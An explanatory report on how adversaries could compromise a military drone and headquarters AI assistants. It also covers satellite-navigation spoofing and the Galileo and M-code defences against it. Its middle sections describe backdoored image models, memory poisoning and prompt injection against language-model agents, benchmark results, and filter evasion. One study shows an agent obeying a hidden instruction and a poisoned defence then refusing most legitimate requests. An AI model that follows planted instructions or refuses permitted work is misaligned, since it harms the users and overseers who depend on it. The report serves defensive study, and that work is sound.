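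The team then sent such settings to real flight controllers. Some sensors stopped reporting, while others repeated a meaningless constant. ArduPilot accepted one such constant as a true reading and calculated that a controller lying still on a table was flipping over. In simulated flights with a one-second attack, the drone crashed in all 11 runs when the readings disappeared, and its emergency logic never reacted. When the last true reading kept repeating, the emergency logic landed the drone safely every time.

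This is evidence that radio energy can alter a chosen stored setting, but only on a bench. The test used a simpler type of connection than the one between the sensors and the main processor on the flight controllers the team examined. An attacker working from a distance would also have to hit the right moment in a message that he probably couldn't observe.

Distance matters less if the victim's computer accepts the attacker's network traffic. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar mention Throwhammer, an earlier attack that caused Rowhammer bit flips over a network. A drone's radio link is probably too slow for that. On the A6000, causing a flip required opening one memory row at least 12,300 times within a few hundredths of a second.

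### Altered files on the ground

Editing a file is usually much easier than flipping bits. Error-correcting memory gives no protection against this, because it only detects changes that occur after the computer has written the data. If an intruder saves a false waypoint in the normal way, the memory calculates new check bits to match it.

Any person or machine that handles Plover's files could alter them. A maintenance laptop can load a false mission or old firmware onto every aircraft a technician connects to it, and an intruder in the update server can reach the whole fleet at once. Adding just 0.01 degrees to a latitude moves a waypoint by 1.1 kilometres.

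Tampering with reference images can be less obvious. Suppose an intruder leaves Plover's pictures of the ground untouched but edits their stored coordinates, so that the error grows steadily from zero at take-off to 200 metres at the crossing 40 kilometres away. Each picture still matches the ground perfectly. Plover flies at 20 metres per second, so the error grows by only 0.1 metres per second, slowly enough to pass the navigation filter's gate. A true satellite position would reveal the error, but Plover relies on the pictures most when it has no satellite signal.

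Audits of American weapons suggest that intruders could often have reached such files. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that military testers routinely found "mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapon systems. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* recounts that in some cases the testers took full control. According to the GAO, some test teams could copy, change or delete data. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled it within a day.

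A 2021 GAO report found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing, but that the signed contracts for three of the five programmes it examined had no cybersecurity requirements. These reports cover tests by friendly teams and contract paperwork, not enemy attacks, and the 2018 findings are now old. They show what an intruder could have done after getting in. Olejnik points out that getting in is hard because many weapons have few connections and use unusual technology.

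There is less evidence of tampering by suppliers. The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, has mentioned incidents that may have been failed attempts to insert malicious parts or code into important weapons, but Olejnik notes that nobody has confirmed them. Old flaws can also survive for a long time because a faulty repair is dangerous. The GAO observed that a bad update, which would be a nuisance in an email system, could be catastrophic on an aircraft or missile.

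### What a captured drone gives away, and what it may carry

A captured drone gives the enemy its maps, its model weights and perhaps its shared keys. Even without altering the weights, the enemy could use them to make patches like those of Jia and colleagues, which required full knowledge of the model.

Tampering can also target whoever captures a drone. In April 2025 Forbes reported claims from Russian social media that Ukraine was loading its drones with malware aimed at Russians who recover them. Some of it allegedly damaged the computer's USB port or blocked the installation of new firmware. Another version reportedly let Ukrainians take over a refitted drone or find its new operator. The idea is practical because soldiers on both sides reuse captured drones, but the claims came from a video, not a published analysis of the code.

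Whether or not those claims are true, technicians should examine a captured drone on a computer with no connection to their own network. Plover's crew should do the same with their own aircraft if it comes back after a night in enemy hands, because its memory card may carry altered files into the ground station. Signed start-up, which makes the hardware check its firmware before running it, helps against altered programs but not against every altered data file.

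### Backdoored models

A backdoor in a recognition model is a hidden rule that changes the model's answer when a particular trigger appears. Suppose Plover's supplier trains a model on 100,000 pictures, and an intruder adds 1,000 pictures of trucks with an orange panel on the roof, labelled "bus". Because training rewards the model for matching the labels, it can learn to identify trucks correctly except when the panel is present. An enemy could then get a truck classified as a bus by putting a sheet of orange plastic on its roof.

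The usual acceptance test would miss this. If none of the 10,000 test pictures contains an orange panel, the model scores as well as an unaltered one. A signature does not help either if the supplier signed the model after the tampering, because it only proves that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier for American road signs that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. The backdoor partly survived retraining for another task, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25 per cent on average. An attacker may not need access to the training data, since Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite experiments that planted backdoors by flipping bits in a finished model.

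Backdoors are hard to find by inspection because no single weight contains the rule. *AI Hacking* (Kurtz, 2025) recommends validating the training data and having specialist teams attack the model before use, but this advice is general and comes without test results. A buyer can at least ask where the training pictures came from and who labelled them, and test the model on pictures with odd stickers, panels and paint. Such tests can find a trigger that somebody thinks to try, but they can't prove that no other exists.

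### Models that learn in the field

A model that continues training after delivery gives an enemy another way to alter its weights. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company founded by researchers at Uppsala University, is developing such models for drones and field computers. In a trial in Sweden in January 2026, a drone using its software located all the potential threats and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle without a direct command from an operator. RBC-Ukraine's *Дроны НАТО обойдут РЭБ*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, also describes a June trial at an air base in Uppsala. Field computers there continued training after they lost contact with the central laboratory. When the link returned, they shared what they had learned.

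Retraining a model in the field could be very useful, because a model that learned to recognise vehicles in a desert may do badly in a town, and jamming may prevent the crew from downloading a better one. But training changes the weights to fit the new examples, so a false example can affect the model long after the picture is gone. If Plover labelled its own pictures and mistook a plywood decoy for a truck, training on that label would make the same mistake more likely next time. RBC-Ukraine doesn't report any tests with deliberately supplied false examples, or any accuracy figures from before and after retraining.

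Sharing can spread the damage. In federated learning, a method that Scaleout hopes to offer across NATO, each computer trains on its own data and the computers combine the results. A simple version averages their proposed changes to each weight. Suppose nine computers propose raising a weight by 0.01, and a tenth, with corrupted data, proposes lowering it by 1:

average change = (9 × 0.01 − 1) / 10 = −0.091

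One computer has reversed the change that the other nine proposed. If the system limits every proposal to between −0.02 and +0.02, the average becomes (0.09 − 0.02) / 10 = +0.007, and the weight moves in the right direction. A patient attacker can still keep each proposal within the limit, as with the navigation filter's gate.

Retraining also makes tampering harder to recognise. Plover's crew can compare a fixed weights file with the hash they noted the evening before, but retraining changes the hash and the supplier's signature no longer matches. The crew could keep the signed original, store the field changes separately, and test the combined model on a fixed set of pictures before the next flight. They would also need to protect those pictures, because an intruder who edited them could make a damaged model pass.

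## Poisoned memory in language-model agents

A staff assistant built on a large language model can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with its weights, because it also acts on text it has saved. The model retains nothing between sessions, so a surrounding program stores this text. Engineers call a model with memory and tools, such as file search or email, an agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into three parts: a store of saved entries, a write function that turns part of the current session into a new entry, and a retrieval function that picks entries for a new question.

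The program usually retrieves memory entries by similarity. It converts the question and every entry into lists of numbers, compares them, and gives the model the closest entries, often about ten, along with the question. The comparison measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether either is true or who supplied it. Memory poisoning exploits this by getting an agent to store false content that it later retrieves and relies on. A false document normally drops out of the agent's working text when the session ends, but a false entry made from it can affect every later session that touches the subject.

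### A false bridge report, a week later

Suppose the enemy knows that Plover's headquarters is listening to its radio traffic, and sends a false message that the eastern bridge can no longer carry trucks.

1. On Monday the assistant reads the intercepted message among forty other reports. It saves the entry "An intercepted message reports that the eastern bridge is closed to trucks."
2. By Wednesday its history has grown too long, so the program has the model condense it. The entry becomes "Eastern bridge closed to trucks."
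3. The following Monday an officer asks which crossing Plover should photograph. The entry closely matches the question, so the assistant retrieves it and recommends the western crossing.

Meanwhile, the trucks cross the eastern bridge unobserved. Nobody broke into the computer, and a hash check on the stored file would find nothing wrong, because the assistant wrote the entry in the normal way. Wednesday's rewriting did much of the damage by removing the words that might have prompted the officer to check. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, because a claim from an untrusted source now reads like the agent's own note.

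### Agents in military headquarters

The clearest public examples of military agents are American. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by mid-2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants to extend it to higher classification levels. The portal began with Google's Gemini, and officials announced on 31 August that they had added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

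Much of the work these agents do is clerical. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use. Google's eight ready-made agents summarise meeting notes, help with budgets and check proposed actions against the national defence strategy, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr, citing the technology site Engadget.

Other agents are closer to operations. A Pentagon task force places specialists in operational units to support battlefield decisions (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Its leader said in November that an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another, built for the White House's football World Cup task force, had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools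 Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). These are the developer's own figures.

The example nearest to weapons is a tool meant to give US commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). In all of these examples, the agent gives text or options to people and does not control a weapon. But a commander who receives options in seconds may not take the time to trace the stored notes behind them.

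The risk depends heavily on whether these agents carry notes from one session to the next, and little is public about whether they do. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers from a curated collection of approved documents, which is much harder to poison than the memory of an agent that selects what to save.

### Four ways into memory

Researchers first studied attackers with more access than an outsider usually has. AgentPoison, published by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues in 2024, places harmful examples in an agent's memory or document collection, and a trigger in a later question makes the agent retrieve them. Dash and colleagues point out that this requires direct access to the memory. The attacker they study can only plant text in web pages, emails, files and other material that the agent reads during normal work, and doesn't know which model the agent uses.

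They identify four routes from such text into memory, which they call write channels:

- **Command:** the text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- **Policy:** the agent's standing instructions tell it to save relevant information, and it judges that the text qualifies.
- **Condensing:** the agent summarises a long history when it reaches a size limit or the session ends.
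- **Procedure:** the agent turns a completed task into a set of steps for future use.

Nine weaknesses make these routes usable.

| Where | Weakness | Routes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't reliably tell instructions from data | Command |
| Model | It loses track of which source supplied a statement | Policy, condensing |
| Standing instructions | The rule about what to save is vague | Policy |
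| Standing instructions | The request to condense doesn't separate trusted from untrusted sources | Condensing |
| Software | Nothing checks an entry before storage | Command, policy, condensing |
| Software | Text from all sources shares one working space | Command, policy, condensing |
| Software | An attacker can trigger condensing by supplying long text | Condensing |
| Software | Nothing checks a new procedure | Procedure |
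| Software | Automatic revision can reinforce a bad procedure | Procedure |

The bridge report needed no command. It entered through the policy route and lost its source through condensing.

### What MPBench measured

The researchers then built MPBench, a collection of 3,240 attack cases in six classes, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model. The first measure is the share of cases in which the malicious content reached long-term memory. The second is the share of those cases in which the agent's response in a later session followed the false entry. The table gives both as percentages.

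| Attack | OpenClaw: stored / then followed | HERMES: stored / then followed |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit command to remember something | 18.3 / 44.2 | 42.7 / 86.3 |
| A command that waits for a common reply from the user, such as "yes" | 67.9 / 13.8 | 76.0 / 92.8 |
| Repetition, so that the claim survives condensing | 45.1 / 11.3 | 85.2 / 69.9 |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3 / 5.9 | 64.5 / 42.1 |
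| An invented record of a past success | 31.7 / 11.7 | 73.3 / 35.5 |
| A task that teaches a harmful procedure | Not applicable | 58.3 / 61.7 |
| Average | 34.3 / 17.4 | 66.7 / 64.7 |

Averaged over the two agents, the first measure is 50.46 per cent and the second 41.05 per cent, but the agents differ too much for these averages to describe either one well. Multiplying the two measures in each row gives the share of all attempts that both entered memory and later worked. This share averages about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. For a plausible false fact, the class closest to the bridge report, it is 0.5 per cent for OpenClaw and 27 per cent for HERMES.

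The difference comes mainly from how the agents handle memory. HERMES saves more readily, starts condensing at 2,200 characters, and inserts its saved memory into every new session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. A designer can therefore lower the risk considerably by making an agent save and retrieve less, but the agent then remembers less of what is useful.

Dash and colleagues tested only one language model. In the email, chat and web cases they also gave the agent the malicious text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. That label may have made the attacks harder than they would be in practice.

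### Why filters for hidden commands miss false facts

Many agents already have filters against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. These filters look for commands or suspicious wording, so they can miss a false memory such as "The eastern bridge is closed to trucks", which contains neither.

Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on their cases. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable signs but only 43 per cent of those without, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. Another, DataFilter, detected 23 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless texts. Retraining a third, PIGuard, on poisoning examples raised its detection rate from 38 to 48 per cent, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 0.3 to 5.3 per cent.

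In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested an attack that used only false facts. It added three short false conversations to the memory for each of 120 questions, such as one in which the user had 15 music playlists instead of 20. These conversations made up 1.2 per cent of the memory, but the share of correct answers fell from 85 to 30 per cent. A four-stage filter rejected none of the 360 false entries, although it caught 83 per cent of indirect prompt injections in another test.

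Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter wouldn't help, because detecting a wrong answer would require already having the right one. This is convincing if the filter has only the text to work from, but less so if a headquarters can compare the claim with yesterday's photograph of the bridge. The filter belongs to Karunanidhi's own company, which makes its poor result more believable.

### The same attack on five memory systems

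Dash and colleagues compared kinds of attack, while Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared memory systems. They added one malicious instruction to a single search result or document, then let the agent carry on with a series of ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat. The benchmark has 155 such series. The table gives percentages for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A series counts as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task.

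| Memory system | Entry stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Series affected, plain wording | Series affected, tuned wording | Mixed tasks after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 46 | 71 | 31 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 25 | 30 | 13 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 17 | 51 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 15 | 40 | 22 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 39 | 67 | 45 |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the instruction, so the differences between systems arose mostly after storage. Graphiti keeps full records of events but retrieves only short facts extracted from them. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the malicious text, but the extracted facts did not include it. "Tuned wording" means that a second model had revised the instruction over several rounds to suit the memory system being attacked.

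A memory well filled with earlier conversations gave some protection, because those conversations competed with the malicious entry. In every system, the attack affected a smaller share of later tasks than when the same mixed tasks were run on an empty memory. Letta, which had been one of the most vulnerable systems, had no affected tasks, but Memora still failed at least once in 45 per cent of the series.

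Copies of a false entry matter most for cleanup. When an agent acts on one, it may save a record of its action that repeats the false content. With tuned wording, 13 per cent of A-MEM's retrievals of malicious content returned only such copies, and another 50 per cent returned copies together with the original. Deleting Monday's bridge entry may therefore leave the claim in several other notes.

### From civilian agents to a headquarters

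All these tests used civilian agents. The same mechanism would apply to a military system that saves text from outside and retrieves it by subject, but the percentages would not, since they varied several-fold with the agent and the memory software.

An enemy may find it easier to get text to a headquarters' assistant than to a civilian one, because intelligence staff deliberately collect the enemy's messages, while an attacker has to hope that a civilian agent opens the right web page. Analysts expect some of those messages to be false, but that helps only if the assistant shows them which claims came from the enemy.

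Memory poisoning may also affect vehicles. Li and colleagues list it among the risks for future robots that keep long-term memory and use tools, and say the likely result is repeated unsafe behaviour.

### Keeping the source attached

Telling the model to name the source in each note is a weak remedy, because the next summary may omit it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the platform record each note's origin separately and use that record, not the note's wording, to determine what the note may authorise. *MemLineage* (2026) adds a digital signature to each entry and a record of the earlier entries it came from. Wednesday's short entry would then still be linked to the intercepted message.

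The platform also needs a rule for notes that draw on several sources. Giving each note the lowest trust level among its sources is cautious, but a single intercept among forty reports would make the whole summary untrusted, and most of the memory would soon be untrusted too. Saving each claim as a separate entry with its own source avoids this. Many intelligence staffs already grade the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information separately, and the software could store those grades with each entry.

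A program can use the recorded source when it ranks entries. Karunanidhi's system adds points for similarity and gives fewer points to untrusted sources. An untrusted entry then outranks a trusted one only if

difference in similarity > penalty for the untrusted source / weight of similarity

With the original settings, the threshold was 0.175. The false statements gained about 0.32 in similarity just by repeating the wording of the question, so they still exceeded the threshold and the defence had no measurable effect. A stronger setting, with a penalty of 0.245 and a weight of 0.45, raised the threshold to 0.54. This excluded the false statements and raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent in a test where most untrusted entries were harmless.

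It failed when the correct evidence came from an untrusted source. The ranking excluded all of that evidence for each of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent. Intelligence staff routinely face this situation, because an intercepted message is untrusted and may also be the only evidence. Karunanidhi suggests instead reserving a share of the retrieved entries for untrusted sources, perhaps three in every ten, but has not built this.

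Some systems give a trust score to the writer of an entry as well as to its source. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a test in which a simulated agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory entries. The agent's trust score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, but the test did not measure the harm done by the false entries. A score that falls gradually would also be of little use against an enemy who needs only one false report about a bridge.

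### Checks and separate stores

*MemPoison* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on checks made before entries are written to memory. Two entries can each pass these checks and still do harm when the agent retrieves them together. For example, one might be a rule that convoys move to the western road whenever the eastern bridge closes, and the other a report that the bridge has closed.

Separate stores allow more checks, because a new entry can start in one agent's private memory and move to the shared store only after passing a second test. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks entries when they are written, when they are retrieved, when they enter the shared store and when another agent reuses them. In one set of tests, groups of agents withstood 88.4 per cent of attacks with all four checks and 65.0 per cent with the retrieval check alone. However, the system learned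 which entries to trust partly by comparing its results with the benchmark's correct answers. A headquarters often learns the correct answer late or never, so the system would probably perform worse there.

Defending against poisoned memory seems to require little extra computing. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on ordinary conversations with no attack. Together they increased the text the models had to process by 4.5 per cent. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. A model that screened new text before storage blocked 0.4 per cent of it. A filter at retrieval removed only 2.2 per cent of the entries it judged, but 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one entry. A reviewer who didn't know the test conditions judged only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified.

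The source check had no downside in that study, but this is weak evidence that it would have none elsewhere, because the conversations had no source labels and the check could never reject anything.

### Expiry dates and human review

An expiry date suits facts that change, such as the state of a bridge. If such entries last five days, Monday's entry expires on Saturday, before the officer asks. But if Wednesday's rewriting gives the claim a new date, it remains valid until the following Monday and may still mislead the officer. Expiry therefore has to be counted from the date of the original observation, and every copy has to keep that date. True entries expire too, so somebody must observe the bridge again. *MemPoison* leaves the fading of old entries to future work, and none of the studies above measures how much expiry dates would help.

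Human review is also untested in these studies, but the time it would add is easier to estimate. The World Cup task force's reporting agent cut a process of about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A five-minute check would raise that to six and a half minutes, about a third of the original time. The reviewer would have to see the intercepted message itself, since the summary looks equally convincing whether or not the message was true. Checking every note would be tedious, so it makes sense to review only those that could change a route or a target.

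### A defence that learns to refuse

Some defences keep their own memory. SED (Self-Evolving Defense) examines an agent's past actions, writes a rule when it finds harmful behaviour, and applies the rule later. Noor and Jiang (2026) showed in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that an attacker can use this learning to block legitimate work.

An instruction hidden in a document told the agent to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified the action as harmful, but the rule it wrote treated adding members as dangerous in itself. After that single episode, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, down from all 50 before. It still did unrelated work normally, and SED stopped all 60 repeated attacks, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have missed the problem. In a headquarters,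 the effect would resemble jamming, because a rule learned from one false report of a bridge closure could make the assistant reject every later report of a closure, including the true ones.

The attack works only if the agent follows the first hidden instruction. Three other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, ignored it, so SED had no harmful behaviour to learn from. But even without an attacker, SED sometimes misclassified legitimate actions as harmful and could learn bad rules from these mistakes.

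Noor and Jiang tried two repairs in a second set of runs, where the poisoned defence let 52 per cent of legitimate requests through. Showing SED a similar but harmless request while it wrote the rule raised this to 82 per cent. Testing each new rule on invented legitimate requests before saving it raised it to 88 per cent. With another model the first repair did better, at 72 per cent against 60 per cent for the second. In some of the remaining failures, the agent refused a request that the stored rule explicitly allowed.

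## Authenticating satellite signals, sensors and radio links

A drone can reject many false signals and commands if every genuine one carries proof of its origin. Civilian satellite navigation had no such proof until Galileo, the European Union's counterpart to GPS, added it on 24 July 2025. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a summary by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the system, describes Galileo as the first to protect civilian users worldwide against spoofing. OSNMA protects only part of what a receiver uses to calculate its position.

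### A key that arrives after the message

Each Galileo satellite broadcasts a navigation message that gives its orbit and the error of its clock. An ordinary message authentication code would not suit a broadcast, because every receiver would need the secret key, and anyone who owned a receiver could then forge messages. A digital signature avoids this problem, but a common type is 512 bits long, and a Galileo satellite has only 600 spare bits in each half-minute of its message.

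OSNMA uses short tags and keeps the key secret until it is too late to misuse it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, set out the sequence, which takes three half-minutes:

1. The satellite sends its orbit and clock data.
2. It sends tags that the operators computed from those data with a secret key.
3. It reveals the key. The receiver recomputes the tags and accepts the data if they match.

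The receiver can therefore authenticate the data about 60 seconds after they arrive. A forger who receives the key in the third step can use it to compute correct tags, but a receiver with the right time can detect that those tags arrived too late.

The receiver must also check that the key itself came from Galileo. The operators begin with a random secret number, hash it, hash the result, and continue until they have a long chain. They then use the keys in reverse order. A toy version replaces the hash with a simpler rule, which squares a number and keeps the last two digits:

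37 → 69 → 61 → 21

The last number, 21, is the root key, and the satellites publish it first. When the next key, 61, arrives, the receiver squares it, gets 3,721 and checks that the last two digits are 21. To predict the key after that, a forger would need to find a number whose square ends in 61. This is easy with two digits, since there are only 100 numbers to try, but Galileo's keys are 128 bits long and there is no known way to reverse its hash faster than trying keys one by one.

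Only the root key needs a digital signature, which Galileo's satellites send in pieces. The receiver checks the signature with a public key from the European GNSS Service Centre. After that, it only has to hash each new key and compare the result with the last key it verified. If Plover's receiver has been off for ten minutes, it has missed 20 keys and has to hash the new one about 20 times to get back to the last verified key.

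Galileo's public specification allows tags of 20 to 40 bits, and the satellites currently use 40. Every 30 seconds, a satellite sends six tags and one key. A random guess at a 40-bit tag has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right. A forger who made one guess every 30 seconds would need about a million years on average to succeed.

The whole scheme depends on the receiver having roughly the right time. If its clock is several minutes slow, a key that became public long ago still looks secret, and a forger can use it. The receiver therefore compares the satellite's time with its own clock:

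difference between satellite time and receiver time < B

B is the largest possible error in the receiver's clock, and with Galileo's usual timing it must be no more than about 15 seconds. A cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million can be off by another 1.7 seconds each day, so it would exceed that limit after about nine days in storage. Plover's crew should set the clock from a trusted source before take-off. Galileo also sends some tags whose key follows five minutes later than usual, for receivers with less accurate clocks.

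### Why a genuine message can still give a false position

A receiver needs more than the message to find its position. It also measures when the signal arrived:

distance to satellite = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time)

The authentication tag covers the satellite's orbit and clock data but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver measures. If an enemy records a genuine signal and retransmits it one microsecond late, the measured distance grows by 300 metres and every tag is still correct. OSNMA's time check doesn't detect the delay, because it tolerates an error of several seconds.

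If the enemy records the signals of all the satellites together with an antenna on a hill and retransmits them towards Plover, every signal has the same extra delay. Plover's receiver treats that delay as an error in its own clock and calculates the position of the antenna on the hill. Steering the drone to a chosen place is harder because the enemy has to delay each satellite's signal by a different amount. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers who proposed this could not separate the satellites' signals and relied on simulation.

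The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges in its article *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) that OSNMA neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. The service lets a receiver identify navigation data that lack valid authentication.

Receivers that combine several satellite systems have a second gap. The civilian signals of GPS, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou have no equivalent protection, so a false GPS signal can still shift a position that also uses authenticated Galileo data. Using Galileo alone would close that gap but leave the receiver with fewer satellites and usually a less accurate position. EUSPA also plans to broadcast authentication data for GPS messages through Galileo.

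OSNMA still makes an attacker's work harder. An attacker using a transmitter like those in Kaliningrad could no longer get fake Galileo messages accepted by a receiver that enforces the check. The attacker would have to re-send genuine signals or defeat the time rule.

### Two weaknesses in OSNMA

Wang and colleagues found that attackers could use both of those routes in some conditions. The first weakness they found is that the receiver checks only that two clocks agree, so an attacker who can influence both can make an old signal look current. Receivers that set their clocks over a computer network are at particular risk if the network doesn't authenticate the time.

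The second weakness is in how OSNMA handles interruptions. Receivers lose signals in tunnels and between tall buildings, so OSNMA lets them discard incomplete data and resume once three complete half-minute blocks have arrived. The receiver then checks the keys and tags but not whether the signal still comes from the satellites, so an attacker can interrupt the genuine signal and substitute a re-sent copy.

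The team reports that all its attacks passed OSNMA's checks. It tested re-sent signals on a commercial Septentrio receiver, but tested forged messages only on a software receiver because the Septentrio receiver did not recognise the output of the team's signal generator. The evidence that the attacks work on commercial receivers is therefore stronger for re-sent signals than for forged messages.

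These attacks exploit how a receiver handles time and interruptions, without breaking the hash or the signature. The attacks that exploit time are harder to carry out against a drone with its own accurate clock. Plover would lose that advantage if its autopilot set the clock from the satellite signal, as MAVLink's guidance suggests for devices that have no clock, because it would then be checking the signal against a time taken from that same signal.

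The European Space Agency tested OSNMA outdoors at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where engineers transmit real jamming and spoofing signals. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that the receivers distinguished genuine messages from maliciously modified ones, but it gives no success rates. This result is compatible with the attacks above because the tags can detect an altered message, but a re-sent message is unaltered.

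### Proving when a signal arrived

Galileo's next service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), is meant to authenticate the distance measurement too. A receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time, which it measures by looking for a known pattern of pulses called the ranging code. Open signals use public codes, so a spoofer can copy them. SAS encrypts the code on one of Galileo's other frequencies.

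That would normally require a secret key in every receiver. Fernandez-Hernandez, Winkel and colleagues (2026), in *Prototyping Galileo Signal Authentication Service*, describe how SAS avoids it:

1. Before the flight, Plover downloads short pieces of the future pattern. The operators have locked each piece with an OSNMA key that the satellites have not yet revealed.
2. In flight, the receiver records a few hundredths of a second of radio signal at set times.
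3. A few seconds later the satellites reveal the key. The receiver unlocks the piece and searches the recording for it, and a match gives the arrival time.

A spoofer doesn't have the key either, so he can't generate the pattern in advance. One position from ten satellites needs 51.2 kilobytes of downloaded data. At one check every 30 seconds, Plover's 80-kilometre round trip, which takes about 67 minutes, needs less than 7 megabytes. Plover needs no internet connection in the air, and the operators currently provide files for up to seven days ahead.

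Thirty seconds is a long gap for an aircraft. Plover flies 600 metres in that time, and a drift of 1 metre per second, as in the PX4 simulation, would add 30 metres of error. The receiver also needs a trusted clock that is accurate to within a few seconds.

A live repeater also remains a problem, because it rebroadcasts the whole signal, including the encrypted pattern, after a delay. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues mention extra checks, such as searching for the weaker genuine signal underneath the false one. EUSPA says SAS will make Galileo positions "fully authenticated", but that is an overstatement unless receivers include such checks.

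Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is late. Its first phase was due to start in 2024, but tests with two satellites began on 3 December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. The centre planned to encrypt the signal on all but three early satellites within 2026. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues date general use to the end of 2026 in one place and early 2027 in another. In July 2026, the centre still described SAS as a future service. According to ESA, Galileo's second-generation satellites will have range authentication for autonomous devices on all the relevant frequencies.

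### The American military signal

The United States protects its forces with encrypted GPS signals, the newest of which is M-code. GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024) describes M-code as stronger than earlier signals, spread over a wider range of frequencies and better encrypted. The added strength and wider range help against jamming. The encryption helps against spoofing because an enemy without the key can't generate the ranging code. M-code therefore protects the distance measurement continuously, whereas SAS will check it every half-minute. As with SAS, encryption alone does not stop an enemy from re-sending a genuine signal.

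Work on M-code began in 1999, and the first satellite that could transmit it went into orbit in 2005. The Pentagon hoped to begin using it across the services in 2009. By May 2024, 24 of the 31 GPS satellites could transmit it, but most weapons still had no M-code receiver. About 700 types of weapon system need receivers, possibly more than a million in total. The Army had fielded nearly 4,000 by July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel*.

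Software faults in the receiver cards for ships and aircraft caused part of the delay. Problems with one maker's card also held up tests on the B-2 bomber, so the Army's Gray Eagle drone went first. Tests on the drone showed that the card was less accurate than the programme required. The Army judged the accuracy good enough, and the Pentagon relaxed the requirement. Tests on a destroyer moved from 2025 to fiscal 2027 because the Navy has to make a ship available. The Air Force now expects to finish operational tests of the cards in that fiscal year, which ends in September 2027.

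The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is more cautious about what the Gray Eagle test can establish. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, its review for fiscal 2025, notes that the drone does not pass position data to GPS-guided weapons, so the office wants another test on an aircraft that does, such as the B-2. The office also warns that full M-code has not been fielded for operational use, which puts American and allied forces at risk. Its detailed assessment of the Gray Eagle test is classified.

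Even after the tests, installation will take years. The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* relays a report by the trade publication SpaceNews that some aircraft and ground vehicles may have to wait until the 2040s or later. It also reports that if a bomb has an M-code receiver but the aircraft carrying it doesn't, the aircraft may give the bomb its starting position from a less secure signal.

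### The cancelled control system

The satellites also need a control system on the ground. The Pentagon ordered a new one, called OCX, in 2010 and expected it in 2016. The Space Force accepted it from the contractor, Raytheon, in July 2025, and the Pentagon cancelled it on 17 April 2026. By then it had cost about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). Tests with the rest of GPS had revealed faults in many functions, and the officer in charge said these would put existing military and civilian services at risk. A few months before the cancellation, the test office had reported that it had too little data to judge whether OCX worked.

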